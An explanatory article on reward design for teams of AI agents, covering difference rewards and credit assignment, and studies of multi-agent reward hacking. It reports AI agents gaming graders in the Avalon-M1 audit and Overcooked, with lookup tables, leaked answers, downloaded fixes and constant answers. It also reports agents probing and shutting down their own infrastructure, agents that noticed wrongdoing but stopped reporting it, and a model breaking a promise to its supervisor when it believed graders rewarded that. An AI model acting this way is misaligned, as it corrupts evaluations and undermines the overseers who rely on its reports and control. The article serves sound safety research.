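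This argument mostly doesn't apply to AI agents that share a reward. A reward is only a number, so designers can credit all ten agents with the full 50. Giving each agent a tenth would work equally well, because dividing every reward by ten doesn't change which action has the highest reward. An agent trained only on the team's reward also has no leisure to give up, so it has no incentive to do less work. Designers could create that incentive by penalising effort, for example by reducing the reward as the agent writes more text.

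An agent that shares a reward can end up idle because of how it learns. Suppose two robots share a reward for carrying boxes through a doorway, and one learns the job first. Whenever the other tries something new, it tends to block the doorway and the reward falls, so training teaches it to stand still. Researchers call this a lazy agent. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, found lazy agents in teams of language models too, and traced them to how the training method GRPO adds up its signal over many turns. The idle robot needs a clearer signal about which of its own actions are useful. Stronger incentives would not help, because it already gets the whole reward.

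### Rewarding the difference an agent makes

In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked how to turn one reward for a whole system into separate rewards for its parts without modelling the system in detail. Their examples included satellite constellations, power grids and chemical plants. They noted that designers of artificial agents have more freedom than people such as antitrust regulators, who must work around what people already want. Because the designers choose what each agent will pursue, they don't need auctions or similar devices to make the agents reveal their preferences honestly.

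*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) formally defines two requirements that the individual rewards should meet. The rewards are factored if, when only one agent changes its behaviour, that agent's reward rises exactly when the shared reward rises. They have high learnability if each agent's reward depends much more on its own behaviour than on everyone else's. Giving every agent the full shared reward meets the first requirement, but learnability is poor in a large team. Rewarding each agent for its own output makes learning easy, but these rewards are often not factored, as with the apple pickers that stripped their orchard.

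A difference reward does well on both counts. Let $G$ be the shared reward, $z_i$ the action of agent $i$, and $z_{-i}$ the actions of all the others. Choose some default action $c_i$, such as doing nothing. The difference reward is the shared reward minus what it would have been if agent $i$ had taken the default action:

$$D_i = G(z_i, z_{-i}) - G(c_i, z_{-i})$$

Now compare two actions, $a$ and $b$, that agent $i$ could take while the others keep theirs. The second term is the same in both cases, so it cancels:

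$$D_i(a) - D_i(b) = G(a, z_{-i}) - G(b, z_{-i})$$

Switching from $b$ to $a$ therefore changes the agent's own reward by exactly as much as it changes the shared reward, whichever default the designers chose.

The proof works for any subtracted quantity that doesn't depend on agent $i$'s own action. Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes two versions. The Wonderful Life utility subtracts the reward under a fixed default, as above. The Aristocrat utility subtracts the average reward over all the actions the agent might have taken. Under some approximations, it has the best learnability of any difference reward, but the average can be hard to compute.

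The subtraction helps by removing the noise that other agents add. If the shared reward is the sum of 100 separate contributions, $D_i$ contains only agent $i$'s own, so the agent no longer needs roughly 100 times as many attempts to learn as it would alone. When contributions interact, some of the noise remains.

Delayed effects make the calculation harder. A traffic-light controller that holds cars back now will change the queues at other junctions ten minutes later. The proof still holds if the designers replace both the controller's action and everything it influenced with default values. They don't have to predict how traffic would otherwise have developed, but they need to know which parts of the record the controller affected.

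### Seven nights at a bar

Wolpert and colleagues tested these ideas on a version of the El Farol bar problem, a standard puzzle about crowding. Every week, each of 168 agents chooses one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with $x$ visitors adds $x e^{-x/6}$ to the shared reward. This contribution is highest with six visitors and falls towards zero as the bar fills up. All the agents used the same simple learning algorithm, with one of three rewards.

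| Each agent's reward | Weeks to reach the best total | Total in week 2,000 of a typical run |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of its night's reward | Never (it got worse over time) | 3.25 |
| The full shared reward | 6,500 | 6.01 |
| Difference reward | Fewer than 220 | 13.05 |

To see why the equal share fails, suppose six agents attend each night from Monday to Saturday and everyone else goes on Sunday. If one agent moves from Sunday to Monday, Monday's total falls from 2.21 to 2.18. The agent's equal share is now 0.31, while on Sunday it got almost nothing, so it moves. Others do the same until about 24 agents attend each night. With the difference reward, the agent would get −0.03 for moving, so it does better by staying on Sunday. The full shared reward also falls by 0.03, but the agent can hardly detect this while 167 others are changing their plans.

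The advantage of difference rewards tends to grow with team size. In the bar problem, agents given the full shared reward did well in small groups and worse in large ones, while the number of agents barely affected those given the difference reward. Tumer and Wolpert ran a similar test in which each agent decides whether to include one faulty sensor in a combined instrument. With 1,000 sensors, the instrument's error under the Aristocrat utility was up to 20 times smaller than under a simple search. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, by Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, agents packed 20 items into as few bins as they could. After 200 steps, they used 3.3 bins on average with a difference reward and 7.8 with the team reward.

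In the bar problem, however, $G$ is highest when six nights have six visitors each and the remaining 132 agents all go on the seventh. Each night's reward is split equally among its visitors, so $G$ is also the utilitarian total of their shares. At this optimum, 36 agents get 0.37 each and 132 get practically nothing. This was the right answer for the researchers because their goal was to maximise $G$. If a bar owner wanted everyone to have a tolerable evening, $G$ would be the wrong measure, and difference rewards would produce the bad outcome more than 30 times sooner than the shared reward did.

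### Precise credit for dropping litter

The derivation holds whether or not $G$ is a good measure, so an action that inflates a flawed $G$ inflates the agent's difference reward by the same amount.

In the litter game, one robot can drop litter for another to collect. Suppose the default is honest work, with A collecting litter and B staying in its own zone. When B follows A, the shared reward is 10 if A drops litter and 3 if A collects it. A's credit for dropping litter is therefore 10 − 3 = 7, but dropping it changes the true value by 0 − 3 = −3, because the streets would have been cleaner if A had collected. While A drops litter, B's credit for following is 10 − 2 = 8, because the shared reward would be 2 if B stayed in its own zone.

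Difference rewards don't make the exploit easier to reach from honest behaviour. If B follows with probability $q$, A's average credit for dropping litter is $7q - 2(1-q)$, which is positive when $q$ is above 2/9, as with the shared reward. Difference rewards do change the speed of learning. If 98 other robots are cleaning the rest of the city and their results also count towards the shared reward, variation in those results makes A's gain of 7 hard to detect in the shared reward, but it is clear in the difference reward. Honest improvements become clearer too, so the team may well do more good work before it discovers the exploit, but it will then need fewer attempts to learn it. This is an inference from the mathematics. The collective-intelligence experiments didn't test it, because they all used a $G$ that their designers were happy to maximise.

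Difference rewards also make the penalty for exposing an exploit clearer to the agent. In the earlier example, an agent's report cuts the team's reward from 10 to 2. If the default action is to say nothing, the agent's difference reward is 2 − 10 = −8. The shared reward also falls by 8, but its noise can hide the connection between the report and the loss.

Individual credit can still help people investigate gaming. After a successful trick, the agent that carried it out and the reviewer that approved the work would both have large difference rewards, while an agent that was only tidying files would have one of about zero. Someone looking into a sudden jump in the score would know which agents to examine first.

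### Five failures in teams of language models

Teams of language models usually consist of an orchestrator, which divides up a task and combines the results, and sub-agents that do the parts. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys how researchers reward such teams and sorts the rewards into eight families. Seven of them each reward one thing: the team's final result, each agent's own result, how well an agent performs its role, individual steps of the work, uses of tools, messages that a judge scores during a debate, or the way the orchestrator organises the work. The eighth mixes several of these with different weights, and most of the larger systems use it.

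Zhang lists five ways in which teams exploit these rewards:

| Failure | What the agents do | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-parallelism | The orchestrator starts sub-agents that do nothing useful, to earn a bonus for parallel work | Reward finished subtasks and real savings in time |
| Free-riding | One agent contributes very little and gets the same credit as the rest | Estimate each agent's contribution |
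| Communication padding | Agents write longer messages because a judge scores them | Reward the outcome of the debate, not its length |
| Tool-spam | Agents make many redundant tool calls because each successful call earns something | Reward tool calls only when they help the final result |
| Verifier collusion | The agents and a judge from the same model family drift together, until the judge's score means little | Check the judge against something other than a language model, such as a formal proof |

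Only free-riding comes from giving agents too little individual credit. The other four come from rewards that designers added on top of the one for the team's final result, often to give the agents a clearer signal. "Collusion" is a slightly misleading name for the last one, because it doesn't require any agreement between the models. If two models share blind spots, training one to please the other will teach it to exploit them.

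### Kimi's two temporary bonuses

The clearest public example of such a mixture comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its model Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents over as many as 1,500 steps, and the company's Kimi announcement says this makes some tasks up to 4.5 times faster. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives the orchestrator's reward as

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

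The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures how well the team did the task. With this term alone, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself, one step at a time, instead of learning to delegate. Moonshot therefore added $r_{\text{parallel}}$, which rewards starting sub-agents.

This bonus is easy to exploit. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each new sub-agent earns 0.02. An orchestrator that starts 100 sub-agents then earns 2 from the bonus, twice the reward for a correct answer. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism and describes it as reward hacking. The second bonus, $r_{\text{finish}}$, counters it by rewarding completed subtasks. But an orchestrator could presumably earn both bonuses by handing out trivial subtasks that are certain to finish.

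During training, Moonshot gradually reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero. The bonuses first get the orchestrator to try delegating, which it might otherwise never do, and then disappear so that only the task's outcome counts. This is a sensible way to use a measure that is informative at first but harmful as a permanent target. However, the orchestrator may return to working alone if the bonuses fade too early, or learn to exploit them if they last too long. Zhang points out that Moonshot hasn't published its schedule and that nobody has a theory of what it should be.

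Moonshot also limits the team's "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. If the orchestrator takes 1 step and its three sub-agents take 4, 6 and 10, the stage counts as 11 critical steps. Splitting the longest job in half would reduce this to 7. Adding twenty idle sub-agents that stop after one step would leave it at 11, so the measure neither rewards nor penalises padding. An orchestrator that learned to start useless sub-agents to earn a bonus could therefore keep doing so after the bonus is removed.

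Moonshot avoids assigning credit to individual sub-agents by keeping them fixed and training only the orchestrator. It does this because a correct or incorrect final answer doesn't show how well each sub-agent did its job. Fixed sub-agents also can't learn to game anything during this stage of training, a benefit that the technical report doesn't discuss.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) instead trains the orchestrator and the sub-agents together. One judge scores the final answer, and a second judge estimates how much each sub-agent's report contributed to it. When that estimate is uncertain, the sub-agent gets neutral credit. This limits the damage from guesswork, but not from confident mistakes, and sub-agents could learn to game the second judge by writing reports that merely look important.

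### Estimating what each model contributed

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies difference rewards to language models. In its method, SHARP, a planner gives subtasks to workers, and one model plays all the roles. A worker's credit is the team's accuracy minus the team's accuracy with that worker's contribution masked. Accuracy on a question is 0 or 1, so a worker gets 1 if the team succeeds with its contribution but fails without it, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if the contribution makes no difference. The full reward also includes the team's accuracy and a score for valid tool calls.

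The method is named after the Shapley value, which divides a group's gains by averaging what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. In the litter game, A's dropping litter adds −2 if A changes its behaviour before B does and 7 if A changes afterwards, so A's Shapley value is 2.5. B's is 3.5, and the two values add up to the whole increase from 4 to 10. Calculating Shapley values for many agents takes a lot of computation, so SHARP only considers what happens when one worker is removed from the finished team. This is a difference reward, and it would give A the full 7.

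Better credit assignment improved results moderately. Over four sets of research questions, a team based on an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 32.6 with SHARP and 30.8 with a comparable method that gave every agent the same reward. A single agent trained alone averaged 27.9. The share of sub-agent calls that harmed the answer fell from 5.5 to 4.4 per cent, and the share that helped rose from 11.0 to 13.0 per cent. After training, more than four-fifths of the calls still made no measurable difference.

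Some of those calls may have been more useful than their credit suggests. If two workers find the same crucial fact, removing either one changes nothing, so both get 0. Shapley values would give each of them half the credit. Assigning credit by removing one worker at a time therefore undervalues independent checks, which matter most when somebody suspects a result is wrong.

The planner's credit has a different weakness. SHARP gives the planner the average of its workers' positive credits. If one of three workers finds everything the team needs, that worker gets a credit of 1, the other two get 0, and the planner gets 1/3. If the planner instead splits the job so that each worker holds one indispensable piece, all three workers and the planner get a credit of 1, although the answer is no better and the team is more fragile. The researchers don't report this behaviour, but the formula permits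 it, because the planner's credit is not a difference reward and the proof above doesn't apply to it.

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) fixes the learning signal without estimating each agent's contribution. Every agent keeps the same team reward, but training compares it with the average reward in the steps where that agent was active. Suppose a team succeeds in half its attempts at a question but uses its search agent mainly when an attempt is going badly, so the attempts that use it succeed only a fifth of the time. The search agent's actions then have an average advantage of −0.6 relative to the team's average, however well it searches. Using the agent's own average instead makes the average advantage zero, and training can distinguish its good searches from its bad ones.

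This mattered most for a team of three agents with separate 7-billion-parameter models. Under ordinary GRPO, the team learned to stop calling its search agent, and its average accuracy was 28.0 per cent, compared with 42.1 per cent for a single agent. With the correction, the team reached 43.8 per cent. When the three agents shared one model, the correction helped much less, raising accuracy from 41.5 to 42.5 per cent. The correction does nothing to prevent gaming, because a trick that raises the team's reward still scores above average for every agent that took part in it.

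### One-onion soup

Difference rewards are only as informative as the shared reward. If a team almost never succeeds at first, $G$ is zero in nearly every attempt and so is every $D_i$. Designers then add bonuses for intermediate steps and must decide which agent gets them. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) shows how much can go wrong in both designing the bonuses and assigning them to agents.

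The experiment used Overcooked, a cooking game. In one layout, a counter separates two chefs, and one has to pass ingredients across to the other. Only a soup with three onions earns the delivery reward of 20. With that reward alone, the chefs earned nothing. The game's built-in bonuses give the acting chef 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for fetching a dish when one is needed, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup, even one that earns no delivery reward. The chefs learned to exploit this. In 150 test episodes they delivered 407 soups, all invalid, and 386 of them contained a single onion.

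The built-in bonuses also went to the wrong chef. Only the chef beside the pot could earn the bonus for adding an ingredient, so the supplier got nothing for passing one over. When Urgun and Gungor kept the same bonuses but split them equally between the chefs, the average return rose from 0.4 to 65.6. They confirmed that individual credit caused the failure by testing a better-designed reward. Moving all the credit for ingredients to the acting chef, without changing the team's total, reduced the average return by 67.7, to 0.4, and the supplier largely stopped supplying ingredients.

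The proposed remedy is to test a reward's incentives before relying on it. For each candidate reward, a diagnostic program replays recorded moments from the game and checks whether useful actions score higher than useless ones. The built-in reward gave 5 more points for picking up a worthless soup than for standing still. A language model uses these measurements to rewrite the reward. Its first version only penalised worthless soups, and the chefs then delivered nothing. They began to cook properly once the reward also gave the supplier a share of the credit for ingredients.

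The final version had an average return of 87.2, compared with 65.6 for the equally split bonuses and 37.3 for a reward that the same language model designed without the diagnostics. Each was trained only five times, and the uncertainty in the comparison with equally split bonuses is large enough that there may have been no improvement. The advantage over a simpler automated method nearly disappeared after twice as much training, at 168.0 against 163.1. More importantly, the diagnostic program worked because the researchers already knew which soups were worthless. It can repair a bonus that conflicts with a goal the designers can check, but not a shared reward that is mistaken in ways they haven't noticed.

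### More signal, more to game

An exact difference reward adds no new measurement, so it has only the flaws of the shared reward. A bonus for tool calls or a judge's estimate of each agent's contribution adds a measurement, which gives agents a new way to score without doing the job. Zhang describes a team rewarded for its final result, its individual steps, its tool calls and a judge's opinion as having four ways to raise its reward, only one of which is tied to a checked answer. In Zhang's survey, methods with many reward terms tend to report smaller gains over their own baselines than methods with few. Gaming might explain this, but the methods ran on different tasks with different baselines, and Zhang treats the explanation as a hypothesis. Nobody has a reliable way to weight the terms either, and every mixed reward in the survey relied on tuning by hand.

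One kind of bonus, potential-based shaping, partly avoids the trade-off. It gives each situation a value and adds any change in that value to the agents' reward, so leaving a situation cancels the gain from entering it. If holding a soup is worth 5, a chef gains 5 when it picks up a soup and loses 5 when it hands the soup over. Ignoring discounting, a valid soup then earns 5 − 5 + 20 = 20 and a one-onion soup earns 5 − 5 = 0. Urgun and Gungor cite proofs that, under certain conditions, such bonuses leave both the best policies and the Nash equilibria of the original reward unchanged. In the litter game, they would preserve both the honest equilibrium and the littering one.

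## What have agents trained on a shared reward been seen to exploit?

Teams with a shared reward have exploited flaws in simulated physics, answers that designers left accessible, and graders that rewarded worthless work. Most of the evidence comes from two projects, one with simulated hide-and-seek players and one with language models. Both show what teams will exploit, but neither is good evidence that a team games its reward more than a single agent would.

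### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world of walls, ramps and movable boxes. At every step, each hider received 1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Each team therefore had one shared reward, with no term for using boxes or ramps.

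The agents went through six phases of strategy as each team adapted to the other. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. The seekers then learned to "surf" by climbing onto a box and riding it to the shelter, which worked because the simulation let an agent holding a box push itself along even when it wasn't standing on the ground. The hiders stopped this by locking all the boxes in advance.

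The hiders also exploited flaws. Some ran out of the arena behind boxes they carried as shields, so the researchers penalised agents for leaving. Others used errors in the contact physics to push ramps out of the play area.

These are borderline cases of reward hacking. A seeker that surfs on a box does find the hiders, so the reward measured what it was meant to. But the skill would be useless to anyone training robots in simulation, because a real box doesn't move when the person standing on it pulls at it.

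Surfing lowered the hiders' reward, so they learned in training to prevent it. A purely cooperative team lacks this protection because all its agents share one reward, and none of them loses reward when one finds an exploit. Somebody outside the team has to look for exploits.

### How Avalon-M1's teams learned

Avalon-M1, published in November 2026 by Zarov and colleagues at the company General Reasoning, gives the most detailed record of what a cooperative team exploits. Their 120-billion-parameter model, Avalon-M1-Mini, runs every agent in an organisation of up to nine. The chief executive agent reads the task, hires the specialists and decides their roles and tools. The agents share files and a message board, and each can read the full record of a teammate's work.

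The organisations trained in 147 environments, each a collection of tasks with its own grader. The tasks included rebuilding well-known programs in another programming language, trading, scientific research and games. Together the environments contain about 2.2 million tasks, and training used 30,509 of them.

The reward for attempt $i$ is the sum of everything that any agent earned:

$$R_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left(r_{k,1} + r_{k,2} + \dots + r_{k,T_k}\right)$$

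Here $n$ is the number of agents in the attempt, $T_k$ is the number of tokens in agent $k$'s record, and $r_{k,t}$ is the reward attached to token $t$ of that record. Suppose one agent earns 5 for passing some tests, another earns 2, and a third earns nothing. The organisation's reward is then 7, and every token the three agents wrote gets the same advantage.

Zarov and colleagues added penalties to this reward. Agents lost points for malformed or failed tool calls, and an organisation lost points for hiring fewer specialists than its budget allowed. The hiring penalty has the same weakness as Kimi's bonus for starting sub-agents, because an organisation could avoid it by hiring specialists and leaving them idle.

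Each attempt also had a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. When time ran out, the organisation kept whatever it had earned. Dividing the work was therefore worthwhile, because several agents could earn more before the deadline than one agent could.

The training taught useful skills, and the average score across 16 benchmarks that were not part of training rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. The exploits below therefore occurred alongside real improvement. The boats and robots in simpler examples also often improve before they go wrong.

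### What the audit found

Zarov and colleagues audited the environments every one to three days during the run, checking 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. They searched the agents' commands for signs of gaming, such as attempts to read a grader's files. They also looked for many sessions with identical scores, often a sign that a fixed answer earns that score. For the three best sessions in each environment, they reconstructed the submitted work and checked what it did.

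| Flaw | How it gave unearned reward | Environments repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Feedback or error messages revealed the reference answer, the marking scheme or the names of hidden tests | 60 |
| Constant answers | One fixed response earned much of the score | 16 |
| Delegation | A program that was supposed to be new passed its work to existing software | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | The solution was still in the files, the project's history or a public website | 14 |
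| Poorly designed rewards | Reward grew with the number of tool calls, or passive or losing play earned as much as winning | 11 |
| Lookup tables | A program stored the right outputs for the public test cases | 2 |

An environment can appear in more than one row. The counts measure how many environments had a flaw that somebody repaired, not how often agents exploited it. This matters most for leaked answers, where the environment itself revealed the information. In SWE-rebench V2, a public collection of software bugs, every failed submission returned the names of the hidden tests, so an agent could benefit from them without looking for them. After the repair, the environment reported only whether the work was correct, the score and the number of tests passed.

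Agents had to search for solutions that were left recoverable in their environments. Designers often build coding tasks by returning a real project to the moment before somebody fixed a bug. The project's later history contains the fix, and several environments left that history in place. In a set of coding tasks released with the MiMo models, the finished code was still available in 519 of 2,698 tasks. A team that copies it passes every test without repairing anything. Zarov and colleagues rebuilt the projects to remove everything later than the starting point.

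The delegation cases came from tasks that asked for a whole system written from scratch in a particular language. One team's database server was supposed to be in Rust, but the Rust program only started a Python program that did the work. One C compiler passed its input to an existing C compiler. A version of git, the file-tracking program, was supposed to be written in Python but used a standard tool to merge files.

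All these programs could give the right outputs, so no test of their outputs would have revealed the problem. The designers wanted a new implementation but measured whether the answers were correct. The researchers now inspect the source code and how the program is built before running it.

In another compiler task, one agent ran an existing compiler on the practice programs and stored the results in a table. The environment was already designed to catch this by retesting each submission on copies of the programs with different variable names and spacing. The table still gave the right output for all 518 altered programs, and the submission scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest one. When the researchers altered the programs more deeply, the table failed on 98.6 per cent of them. They think the only complete fix is to generate new programs for every test.

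Agents can exploit a test by always giving the same answer if that answer is correct in most cases. One task was to write a graphics driver, which must, among other things, compile small programs called shaders and reject invalid ones. Rejection was the correct response in 93 per cent of the visible shader compilation tests, so a driver that rejected every shader did very well. Rejecting everything accounted for about 80 per cent of each of the three highest scores, which were between 0.71 and 0.76. The points from rejection alone exceeded the best honest driver's total score of 0.37.

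Such answers can also be common. In a task to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers, an interpreter that printed "error" every time scored 28.74 points, three-quarters of the best honest score. Of 225 sessions, 53 finished with exactly that score.

A better scoring rule can remove this advantage. Let $a$ be the share of valid cases that a program accepts and $b$ the share of invalid cases that it rejects. One of the rules that Zarov and colleagues adopted gives a score of

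$$J = a + b - 1$$

A perfect program scores 1. A program that rejects everything has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so it scores 0, although it would be right 93 per cent of the time on a test like the one above. Guessing by coin toss also scores 0, because $a$ and $b$ are both one half.

An environment for testing cryptographic software multiplied $a$ by $b$ instead. The product is zero for a program that always returns the same verdict, but 0.25 for one that guesses by coin toss. In a simulation, a program that guessed this way would have scored about 12,200 in that environment, compared with 1,500 for an incomplete but honest implementation.

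Some advantages are harder to remove because they come from the model's original training. In a cricket-betting environment, the agents won 61.8 per cent of their bets, when well-calibrated market odds implied 57.5 per cent. Zarov and colleagues say this is consistent with the model having memorised results from the text it was first trained on, in which case the profit measures memory rather than forecasting skill.

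### Closing one route to the answer

When researchers removed a solution from one place, agents often looked for it in another. OpenSWE, another collection of coding tasks, had included each project's later history. After the researchers removed that history, agents in 24 of 66 audited sessions downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. In SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 perfect scores came from such downloads.

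The difference in scores creates a strong training signal. Suppose 6 of 16 attempts at a task download the fix and score 0.58, while the other 10 score 0.05. The mean is about 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.26, so the attempts that downloaded the fix get an advantage of about +1.3 and the others get about −0.8. If the agents in an attempt share a common advantage, every agent that took part in a downloading attempt gets the +1.3.

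Some tasks require agents to install software or download models, so the researchers could not disconnect every environment from the internet. They instead set rules for what each environment could reach, and enforced them from outside the machines that the agents controlled. The rules also had to cover unexpected sources, such as public libraries of software packages, which often carry later versions of the project that a task asks agents to repair.

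Gaming may have moved in this way because the agents acquired a general habit of looking for finished answers. Or they may have learned several separate tricks, and the second-best became the most rewarding once the best stopped working. Either explanation fits the audit results. Testing the agents in an environment with an entirely new kind of flaw could distinguish between them, because only the general habit would help agents exploit it.

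During the run, Zarov and colleagues made 305 repairs to 114 environments. They first noticed many kinds of flaw by observing the agents' behaviour rather than by reading the environments' code, so inspection before training would have missed many of them. The repairs also caused problems. In 23 environments, the team had to correct faults such as checks that blocked honest work or limits that hid an agent's results.

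Some agents also went beyond their tasks and probed the systems that ran them. This happened in 25 environments. In one of these, which taught computer security, it happened in 23 of 146 sessions. Some agents tried to shut down parts of the system, which ended their own sessions. The researchers found no case in which an agent obtained passwords or other credentials.

### Was the shared reward to blame?

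The study doesn't show that shared rewards cause more gaming than individual ones. Its audit counts flaws by environment and doesn't break down gaming by team size, and the study has no matching single-agent training run for comparison.

About a fifth of the attempts used a single agent, so gaming could have been broken down by single agents and teams, but the comparison would have been hard to interpret. The single agents had the same weights as the teams, so if a team learned to look for a fix on GitHub, the same model working alone would have learned it too. Teams also do more work per attempt. On 11 of 12 benchmarks, an organisation with eight specialists wrote four to eight times as much text as a single agent. A higher rate of gaming per attempt among teams could therefore come from that extra work rather than from how the researchers assigned reward.

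The individual cases suggest that the shared reward wasn't necessary for these exploits. A single agent can copy a fix, store a table of answers or reject every shader. Unlike the litter game, none of the exploits described in the audit needs two agents to play different parts. Zarov and colleagues identified a form of coordinated tampering that some of their checks might miss, but they hadn't seen any agents attempt it.

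One group of flaws came from having several agents. In 24 environments, agents interfered with one another when they used the same files, counters or grader at the same time. These were classified as grading faults, and the counts don't show whether any organisation benefited from them.

Agents might also have reduced gaming by checking their teammates' work, but more reviewing doesn't necessarily mean less gaming. The share of organisations in which at least one agent reviewed a teammate's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent during training. This counts any message that evaluates a teammate's work and gives a verdict, whether the reviewer found a bug or approved a trick. Finding a bug also raises the shared reward, while objecting to a successful trick lowers it.

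### Agents that refused but did not report

Zarov and colleagues ran their three staged safety scenarios at ten points in training, 30 times at each point. In one, a group of eight agents could take control from a human committee. In another, a company asked its engineers to sign a doctored safety report. In the third, agents faced a task they could not solve, and others urged them to join a cyberattack that would earn them credit for the task.

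| Scenario | Harmful act | Reports to humans at step 50 | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from a committee | No agent did it | 100% of runs | At most 7% from step 100 |
| Doctored safety report | At least 99% refused to sign | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |
| Cyberattack | No agent took part | 77% of runs | 20% at step 100, 0–3% from step 150 |

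The agents kept noticing the problem long after they had almost stopped reporting it. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the people in charge in 97 to 100 per cent of runs up to step 180. This fell to 70 per cent at step 200. The last three checkpoints are slightly less comparable with the rest because the researchers changed the model that played the agents urging an attack.

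The researchers did not test their explanation that training never rewarded reports to outsiders. Testing it would require a second training run that rewarded such reports. They first tested the model after 50 training steps, so the results don't show how often it reported before it trained on the shared reward. Other researchers have found that a single model reports wrongdoing less often when its task is more complex or it has other options, which suggests that a decline need not come from teamwork.

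The refusals are encouraging but a poor guide to how the model behaved in training. At step 170, an agent in the cyberattack scenario declined to join an effort "to get credit for undone work", but agents in the same training run earned such credit by copying other people's fixes. The attack was more serious, and the scenario made it obvious that something was wrong, so the agent had much more reason to stop and think than one copying a file that happens to contain the answer.

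The model also did not become more cooperative in general. During training, the share of organisations in which a specialist planned or offered help to a teammate rose from 10 to nearly 60 per cent, but agents often cooperated less in games with individual payoffs. In one game, eight agents each chose between a small guaranteed payoff and a larger one that required six of them to cooperate. The share that chose to cooperate fell from 98 to 56 per cent. In another, agents could contribute to a common fund, and their average contribution fell from 81 per cent of their money at step 100 to about half at the end. When they could punish one another for giving too little, it stayed between 94 and 97 per cent.

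Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation lasted where something enforced it or where it benefited the agents within the episode. The agents in the first game talked more about the risk of relying on others, but not more about their own interests. The model thus seems to have learned to help teammates where the reward favoured it, rather than to have acquired a general disposition to help.

### Models that pursue the grader

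A model can learn particular behaviours that happen to earn a high reward, or it can learn to work out what the grader wants and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking overlaps with reward hacking, but either can occur without the other. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) illustrates this with a few cases. The boat that circled in a lagoon hacked its reward without any concept of a grader. A model that considers faking its test results, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it.

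Reward-seeking is hard to detect, because a model that pursues the grader's approval and one that shares its designers' goals behave identically whenever the grader is right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of model by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbook passages. The first copy's documents implied that graders reward one style of code while another authority, such as the user, prefers a different style. The second copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then asked both to write code.

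For a style $f$, write $G_f$ when the documents imply that the grader rewards $f$, and $D_f$ when they imply that the other authority prefers it. The symbol $\neg f$ stands for the opposite style. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If the first copy used the style in 80 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed the user would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero. Using two opposite sets of documents matters because reading a lot about a style may make any model use it more, regardless of who the documents say likes it.

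Højmark and colleagues applied this test to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap grew from the early to the late stages, while the corresponding gaps between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, changed much less. The model had become more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

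The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports results from an honesty test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it cannot finish its task without it. A late version of the model broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that graders reward finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, but only 9 per cent of the time when it believed the opposite. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

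The late version was already breaking the promise at nearly the higher rate before it read any of the documents, so they didn't cause its dishonesty. They made it honest, but only when they implied that the grader rewarded honesty. A model like this could pass an honesty test because it has inferred that honesty is being graded, and then behave differently when it thinks it isn't.

The researchers checked the method on models they knew to be reward hackers. Redwood Research had trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to hack less thoroughly. If learning to hack generally makes models more attentive to graders, then leaky environments like those in Avalon-M1's training could teach that attentiveness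 as well as individual tricks. This is an inference, since Redwood deliberately trained its models to hack.

Reinforcement learning may not generally widen the gap. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Reward-seeking has grown in one of the two models tested so far.

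In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some of a model's traits more common. The framework is meant to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The researchers checked it against several models and training set-ups.

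*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

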